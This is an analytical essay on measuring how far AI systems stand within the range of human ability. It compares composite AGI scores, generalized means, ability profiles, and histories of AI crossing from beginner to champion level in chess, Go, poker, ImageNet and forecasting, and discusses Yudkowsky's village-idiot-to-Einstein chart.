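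Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are also a choice. GPT-5's total would be 66% if its three best abilities counted double, and 49% if three of its worst (memory storage, speed and working memory) did. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half of its score to the senses and movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues largely leave out as physical rather than mental. A language model with perfect scores for reasoning and zero for the senses and movement would get 50% on that scale.

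### Means that punish weakness

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers an AI that scores 90% on processing speed and 0% on long-term memory storage. Its speed adds 9 points to its AGI score, even though it can't retain anything new between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. They compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

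Another solution is to change the average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the generalized mean of the n scores s₁ to sₙ:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the combined score is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. For a system with scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18. A system that scored 50 on both would get 50 from all three.

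A true geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its overall score zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. He reports an ordinary average of 58 for GPT-5 (from slightly different scores than those in the table), a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0. His preferred measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

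The geometric mean depends heavily on the tiny number that replaces a zero. For the ten scores in the table, it is about 15 if a zero becomes a millionth of full marks, but about 39 if it becomes 1%. We can't determine from the test whether GPT-5's memory storage is a millionth or a hundredth of an adult's. To illustrate the effect on R, we can assume that a typical person scores 60% on every ability and a top human scores 95%. These figures are invented, but because each person's scores are all equal, every kind of mean gives 60% for the typical person and 95% for the top human.

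| Way of combining GPT-5's scores | Result | R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57 | 0.09 |
| Geometric mean, replacing zero with 1% | 39 | 0.61 |
| Geometric mean, replacing zero with a millionth of full marks | 15 | 1.28 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1.71 |

GPT-5 is almost level with the typical person on the ordinary average, but on the geometric mean it may be farther below the typical person than the top human is above, depending on how we replace a single score of zero. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small improvements in the weakest ability. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0 to 30% while nothing else changes. This raises the ordinary average of the scores in the table from 57 to 60, and the geometric mean from about 15 to 54.

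Fourati's measure gives GPT-5 a score of 24%, which is closer to the model's ARC-AGI-2 results of about 10 to 18% than 58% is. He takes this as support for the measure, but it is weak evidence. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles test a much smaller set of abilities, and there is no reason why 24% on one scale should correspond to 24% on the other.

The right mean depends on how the abilities combine in a particular kind of work. If a task requires every ability, as in Shockley's account of publishing a paper, one complete failure ruins the result and something like the geometric mean is appropriate. If different people or programs can do different parts, a weakness matters much less. Users can already work around a model's poor memory by putting a long record into its prompt, and around its unreliable recall of facts by letting it search. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions"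 and argue that they make systems look more general than they are, since a long prompt is expensive and eventually fails on work that takes weeks. For a task that takes an hour, however, the workaround may be as good as the real ability.

### Profiles without a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, compares AI systems with people one ability at a time and doesn't combine the results. It also lists ten abilities, but its list differs from the other one by including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and leaving out speed, which depends partly on hardware. Leaving speed out of the other list would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 60%.

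To evaluate a system, researchers give it many unpublished tasks for each ability. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least secondary school, then calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each ability. Under the framework, they evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, but people should have the same tools, and a memory test is a poor measure of memory if the system can look up the answers.

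The human sample would give a value for T, though a somewhat high one, because it excludes adults with less schooling. It would also give a value for G up to about the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues caution that no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of human ability. The framework is still a plan, since the paper profiles only hypothetical systems and several abilities, including learning and attention, lack good tests.

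A system above the human median on all ten abilities would be above T whatever the weights, so this standard avoids the arguments about composites. But most people don't meet it. If human scores follow bell curves and each pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten. Under the framework, a system below the median on even one ability has "significant cognitive weaknesses", and the same would then be true of ten people in 11. A fairer comparison would take into account how many of a typical person's abilities are below the median, and by how much.

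AI systems seem to have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several recent systems, using a method in which success depends most on the weakest relevant ability. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates, but the order of abilities was much the same across systems. Language, social understanding and factual knowledge were among the strongest, while planning actions and keeping track of out-of-sight objects were among the weakest. If all systems share this pattern, a single score may rank them against one another fairly well but still compare them poorly with people.

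### The case against a single line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel say they think any composite measure of general intelligence is an arbitrary choice. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, but they say there is no correct way to list or weight those goals and environments. One detailed model could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible model could give it a very different number.

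They also object to using human abilities as the standard. People are good at learning languages but bad at abstract logic, and they would fail immediately in most of the universe, including the deep sea and interstellar space. They argue that faulting a chess computer for being unable to drive a car is a little like faulting humans for echolocating worse than dolphins.

The weights greatly affect the overall score of a jagged profile, and nobody has a neutral way to choose them. But the argument is stronger against exact scores than against every overall comparison. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess computers and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If all plausible weightings give the same order, we can make the comparison without a neutral way to choose among them. A judge could therefore calculate R with many weightings and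 report the range.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "strange" if its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern. We should expect such an intelligence to make errors that few people would. For example, researchers can make an image classifier label a photograph as something completely different by altering it so slightly that nobody notices. Critics have taken such failures as proof that the programs understand nothing. In reply, Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people in much the same way, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence.

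This is a good reply to anyone who would dismiss a system because of one absurd mistake. Such mistakes still matter, because even rare errors can ruin a long task, so a test should also measure how often they occur.

Defenders of the single line can accept all this and still find the line useful for describing a trend. If AI goes from being worse than people at almost everything to being better at almost everything, it has surpassed them, however unevenly it improved. A model at (9, 8, 4, 4) would still be very uneven, but it would be above our top human on every ability. R would be above 1 with any weights, ranging from 1.3 to 3. On this view, it doesn't matter much if a future system is superhuman at mathematics but only very good at everyday tasks such as ordering pizza.

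The reply works when a model has passed people on none of the abilities or on all of them, but not when it has passed them on only some. It also assumes that developers will eventually fix the remaining weaknesses. Many have disappeared quickly, as GPT-5's scores for reasoning and mathematics show, but GPT-5 still scored zero for memory storage. In September 2026, the research firm Forrester declared that GPT-6 Astra was AGI in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, but noted that Astra loses whatever it learns at the end of a session. Astra qualified because Forrester's definition requires only a fairly basic level of learning, collaboration and tool-building. A system with the same limitation would lose most or all of the points for memory storage in the ten-ability score.

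The choice of tasks can also favour the models. The essay *Measuring artificial intelligence on human benchmarks is naive* claims that GPT-4 was "arguably way past human intelligence already". Developers train language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. According to the author, people can compete at this only on the few words they care about, such as the name of the country after "Nairobi, the capital of". The model has to predict all the other words too, and the author says that even the much weaker GPT-2 was superhuman at this. The author argues that if GPT-4 also rivals people on the small part of the task that matters most to them, its ability over the whole task must be far greater.

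This is plausible as a claim about predicting text, and it would put R above 1 for that task. It doesn't follow that GPT-4 was more intelligent by an objective measure, because the essay only replaces a set of tasks that suits people with the one task that GPT-4's developers trained it to do. By the same reasoning, a bat would be far more intelligent than a person because it is better at interpreting sonar. The author admits having no principled way to measure generality. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, estimated that GPT-4 had 27% of the abilities of a well-educated adult.

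## Distance measured as development time

One way to avoid arguing about units and weights is to measure the gap between two levels of ability by how long AI took to cross it. The method is to date the first system that did a task as well as a beginner, the first that matched a typical person and the first that matched the best person, and to treat the years between those dates as distances. If y(X) is the year in which some system first reached level X, then

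R = |y(A) − y(T)| / |y(G) − y(T)|

The calculation works only where AI has already reached the best people, because otherwise nobody knows y(G).

### How long AI took to cross the human range

Researchers at AI Impacts looked for these dates on several tasks.

| Task | Beginner level | Upper human mark | Years between | What the upper mark is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | The highest human rating |
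| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 | The world's top-ranked player |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Six draws with the world champion |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 | A strong professional |
| Sorting photographs (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | One trained person |
| Diabetic retinopathy | No date | 2016 | Unknown | Eight eye doctors |

Chess programs reached the human range almost at once, then took half a century to surpass the best players. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete program, from about 1957, seems to have played like a beginner. In the 2008 chart, by contrast, most of the distance lies below the human marks. But the chess timeline starts with the first program, so it leaves out all the work of inventing computers.

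The evidence for the lower dates is weak. The chess date comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source. For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied partly on estimates by a programmer who had written a successful Go program, because early programs didn't play in tournaments and had no ratings. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, AI Impacts infers that Arthur Samuel's program was at least a beginner in 1956 partly from a rise in IBM's share price after a demonstration to shareholders. For the video game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, relied on private conversations with people who write programs for tournaments. A five-year error in a lower date matters little if the crossing took fifty years, but it is longer than the whole crossing if that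 took three.

The upper marks aren't equally high either. In 2006 the chess program Rybka had a rating of 2902, higher than any human had reached. The draughts program Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley, who had pancreatic cancer and withdrew from their match after six draws. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a StarCraft professional who seems to have ranked 13th in that year's championship circuit. A year later it could defeat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019). The full crossing in StarCraft therefore took more than 20 years, but how much more is unknown.

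AI crossed the human range fastest on ImageNet, where a system gets five guesses at a photograph's category, perhaps because the upper mark is low. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the lower mark is 81% correct, the median score of five people (the researchers and their friends). The upper mark is 94.9% correct, the score of the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred pictures. Popular games such as StarCraft attract exceptional talent, as AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out, but nobody sorts photographs competitively. If thousands of people had trained for ImageNet since childhood, AI might have needed longer to pass the best of them.

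Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* says AI took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates it gives, 1996 and late 2016, are twenty years apart. We also can't infer much about later systems from the date of the first good one. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans, in which most did no better than human graders. The share of cases each algorithm caught ranged from 51% to 86%.

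Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, adds backgammon, where AI took about two decades to cross the human range, and concludes that general AI will probably take some time to get from the level of the least capable workers to that of AI researchers. If AI crosses the human range gradually in many separate skills, and at different times, its combined ability shouldn't improve much faster than the individual skills do. She admits that the best-documented cases are board games, which could all be exceptions, and that AI crossed the range quickly in arithmetic and some narrow perceptual tasks.

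### R in years

Most of these histories have no date for a typical person. In chess, the median adult is probably no better than a beginner, so 1957 can serve as y(T). Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, then has an R of 40/49, or 0.82. If T is instead the average player, rated about 1500, y(T) is unknown but must fall between 1957 and 1978, when the program Chess 4.7 was already playing at expert level. Deep Blue's R is then between 0.68 and 0.82, so the missing date makes little difference. StarCraft has no y(G) and diabetic retinopathy has no y(T), so R can't be calculated for either.

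*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that used AI Impacts' method, gives a date for above-average play in limit Texas hold 'em poker. The first serious program, ORAC, was playing by 1983, Loki was better than average in 1997, and Cepheus was unbeatable in 2015. If ORAC was below average, its R is at least 14/18, or 0.78. But most adults have hardly played poker, and ORAC was apparently better than a first-time player. If T is a first-time player, AI had passed T by 1983, and Loki's R is at least 14/32, or 0.44.

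On ImageNet, the choice of human marks reverses the answer. The winner of the first annual contest, in 2010, had an error rate of 28%. By AI Impacts' dates, AI took two years to get from there to the level of an untrained person and three more to reach that of a trained person, so R is 0.67. The poker project uses the trained person's 5.1% error rate as its *average* human, which AI reached in 2015, and counts half that rate as superhuman, which AI reached in 2017. This puts the 2010 system five years below T and G two years above T, so R is 2.5. AI Impacts' version is better, because somebody who has practised on hundreds of pictures isn't typical, and half the error rate of the best person tested isn't a measure of human ability.

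Forecasting is a recent example involving language models. In 2024, the general public's median forecast still ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters. By July 2026, several AI systems roughly matched the superforecasters, so AI took about two years to go from the public's level (T) to the superforecasters' level (G).

### What a year of development contains

A year of developing forecasting systems doesn't represent the same amount of work as a year of developing chess systems. Suppose developers spend $1 million a year for ten years to get from a typical person's level to the model's, and then $100 million in a single year to get from there to the top human's. R is 10/11, or 0.91, if measured in years, but 10/110, or 0.09, if measured in money. When annual spending grows, measuring in years makes the later part of the distance look short.

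Computing power similarly affects development time. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50% of the progress in chess programs to faster computers and the rest to better algorithms. The chess dates also depend on which computers are included. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tracks programs on ordinary machines from a rating of 1631 in 1984 and shows them passing human players by 2005. A program on a much larger machine might have passed them earlier.

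General AI might also gain more from each increase in computing power than chess programs do. Grace reports that chess programs improve by 30 to 60 Elo points when their hardware doubles. At that rate, it would take 33 to 67 doublings to cover the 2,000 points from beginner to champion through hardware alone. She very roughly estimates that human players would gain 300 points if their brains doubled in size, so about seven doublings would cover the same distance. But doubling brain size means an increase of about seven standard deviations, far beyond anything in the data, so her estimate is little more than a guess.

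Development time also depends on how much attention a problem gets. Between 1996 and 2016, researchers published several systems for detecting diabetic retinopathy, but none beat experts at both detecting the disease and correctly identifying healthy eyes. Google's system then matched the experts. A chart of those twenty years may mostly show when a rich company with a new method started working on the problem.

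### The argument from similar brains

Before language models, the main reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly was the anatomical argument behind the 2008 chart. If only small changes in design separate the least intelligent person from the most intelligent, an engineer who has built a machine as capable as the least intelligent person should soon have one as capable as the most intelligent.

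Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replies that the smartest people may just be better copies of the same design, rather than having better designs. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The slow cars are slow because something in them has broken, such as a fuel tank. A mechanic can fix that in an afternoon because somebody has already designed the rocket car. Someone building the world's first car has no such design to restore, though the yard might lead them to expect that a few small changes would take their car from two miles an hour to hundreds.

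Harmful mutations could produce the same pattern in people. Suppose each child is born with one new mutation that slightly impairs thinking, and natural selection removes 1% of such mutations in each generation. The average person will eventually carry 100 of them, because selection then removes them as fast as they arise. By chance, many people will carry about 90 or 110. If each mutation lowers IQ by 1.5 points, the standard deviation of IQ is 15. These numbers are invented, but none of them depends on how hard it is to design a better brain, so we can't infer that difficulty from the spread in IQ.

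Grace allows that the spread in human ability would be evidence about design if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to how hard it is to design a slightly better brain. A reader also objected that computers might quickly become better copies of their own design. Grace answered that the best current AI is by definition the best anyone has built, and that it would be strange for developers to have a good design but only broken copies of it.

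This answer now looks too strong. GPT-6 Astra's score on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 rose by more than half when it could keep its hidden reasoning between moves. Much of the ability was already in the model, and changing the software around it was enough to release it, like mending the fuel tank. Grace's main point still holds, that the similarity of human brains doesn't show that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly. But it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow either, so the evidence for a slow crossing has to come from cases such as chess.

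### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025, a user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart with the "tiny gap" between the village idiot and Einstein was "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that the distance was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1. He also said his peers had made a clear bet against him on this case, and that he had won.

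Seven percent of 75 years is about five years, which would put the start of the crossing roughly at the time of GPT-3, counting back from 2025. If it instead began with GPT-4o and o1, which came out in 2024, it had lasted only a year or so when he wrote, or less than 2% of the 75 years. Both figures count only the time that had passed, since AI had not yet reached Einstein's level.

Yudkowsky didn't name the bet, but it was probably the one with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The two had debated the speed of AI progress in 2021. Two systems built on language models reached the gold standard in 2025, earlier than Christiano had thought likely. This is good evidence that Yudkowsky judged the pace of AI mathematics better than Christiano did, but weak evidence about the gap on the chart, because the bet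 was about the date of one achievement, not the time between two levels.

Yudkowsky had made a similar concession after GPT-4 came out, when he said in an interview that it was staying in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had pictured. A LessWrong user had also tried to turn the chart into a forecast. If GPT-2 was roughly at a chimpanzee's level and GPT-4 was above the village idiot, AI had covered that gap in four years, and the much smaller gap to Einstein should have taken a year at most. The forecast was wrong, but it relied on comparing GPT-2 to a chimpanzee, which hardly anyone would defend in detail.

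LessWrong users then disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Some had always taken the chart to be about the vast space above Einstein, a claim that the progress of language models can't refute. *My Childhood Role Model* supports their reading, since it gives no dates. Others remembered a claim about speed, and one who had worked at Yudkowsky's research institute had understood him to mean days, weeks or months. Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson supports this second reading, since he expected a sudden rise in capability on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Yudkowsky joined the discussion and settled part of the dispute by saying he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

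That leaves his claim in the Hanson debate open. He expected AI to jump at some point to a level far above anything else around. Several years of steady progress by human engineers show that the jump didn't happen as AI entered the human range, but it could still happen later.

Two other replies defended the chart. The first was that it had predicted something important about language models, because the best and the mediocre ones have much the same architecture and training, just as Einstein and the village idiot have much the same brain. This is true, but it also supports Grace, since it shows again that similar designs can perform very differently. The second was that the crossing may not have started. If AI still can't do a whole job on its own as well as the worst professionals, it hasn't reached the lower mark, whatever its exam results. This is reasonable if the marks stand for independent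 work, but then nobody can test the chart until AI does such work.

### Explanations for a slow crossing

Some of those who accept that AI crossed the human range slowly think that language models aren't very clever, but have learned so many facts and methods that they can compete with people who are. On this view, the models move slowly through the human range because performance rises more slowly with added knowledge than with added intelligence. The main evidence is that AI needs more material to learn from. A person improves far more from 1,000 games of chess or Go than a program does. A critic replied that developers have hardly tried to make game programs learn from few games, because a program can easily play itself millions of times. The networks are also far smaller than brains, and larger networks learn more from the same data.

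Results from 2026 count against the strong form of this explanation. The ARC-AGI-3 games require no special knowledge, yet models went from failing almost completely in March to beating the human baseline on most levels in September. If the models had practised on similar games, their apparent quick learning could still be knowledge of how such puzzles usually work. But if every problem-solving method counts as knowledge, no result could contradict the explanation.

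Another proposal is that training on human text quickly brought models to a roughly human level and then stopped helping, because the internet has plenty of ordinary writing to imitate but far less brilliant reasoning. A chess program can get past this limit by playing against itself, since the rules determine who won, but no similar rules determine whether an essay is good.

Critics answered that there had been no slowdown, because measures such as METR's time horizon had kept rising at least as fast after GPT-4 as before. A defender replied that the relevant contrast is within the development of a single model, because training takes it from random noise to a nearly human level in months, while each step beyond that level has required new research. The two sides were partly talking about different spans of time.

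The gains of 2026 fit this proposal fairly well. They were very large in mathematics and programming, where many answers are easy to check, while models still did poorly on the parts of METR's newest tests that required judgement. The persuasion results also roughly fit. Models beat elite debaters, but they only tied with the coached debaters when limited to a human pace and length, which is about what we would expect from very good imitation plus speed.

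Harth (2025), in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, argues that human thought combines a thought generator, which produces ideas unconsciously, with a thought assessor, which examines them deliberately, and that language models have only the generator. The generator went from below human level to above it in a few years, much as the chart implied, but improving one component without the other has diminishing returns.

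Harth's example is a puzzle about seven numbered cards in a circle. Four adjacent cards must each have two neighbours that match each other, and the other three must not. One solution is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. Few people could guess it, but many could find it in a few steps. Early GPT-4 guessed, and a version from June 2023 wrote out its reasoning but usually made a mistake. DeepSeek's models and o3 could check a conclusion and start again, which partly makes up for the missing assessor. Harth guessed these models could manage about four dependent steps, while research that takes a person years needs many more. He thought models might gain one reliable step every few months, and that human-level AI was perhaps 15 years away.

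Readers objected that companies with billions to spend would soon build an assessor if that was all they lacked. One reader extrapolated that the length of task models could complete would grow from 30 minutes to 64 hours in three and a half years, which is seven doublings at six months each. Harth replied that progress wouldn't be exponential, and that the next two or three years would mostly settle whether long reasoning was "a single trick".

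So far, the evidence favors the readers' view on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, many of which must require long chains of dependent steps. But Harth expected models to have more trouble with reasoning that is hard to verify, and most of all with inventing new concepts. Models did poorly in METR's tests at judging philosophical arguments and designing new tests for AI, which is at least consistent with that prediction.

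Chess programs were superhuman at short tactics long before they could beat the world champion, because their strategic weaknesses held them back. This suggests that, more generally, a system's results depend mostly on its strengths while it is far below human level and mostly on its weaknesses once it nears the top of the human range. Progress can therefore seem to slow in the human range even if every part of the system keeps improving.

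Explanations that depend on human text or on the design of language models cannot account for the decades AI took to get from beginner to champion level at chess, draughts and poker. The simplest explanation that covers those games is that people differ widely in ability, so a steadily improving system takes a long time to cross the range. This also fits the wide gaps in what people produce at work.

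However, a wide range doesn't tell us how fast AI will cross it. Forecasters presumably differ a good deal in skill, as chess players do, yet AI took about two years to go from the public's level to the superforecasters' and 49 years to go from a chess beginner's level to beyond the champion's. In mathematics, it took only about two years to get from o1 to Astra's score on research-level problems. The fast gains of 2026 therefore don't show that the human range is narrow, because developers with far more money and computing power may just be covering a long distance quickly.
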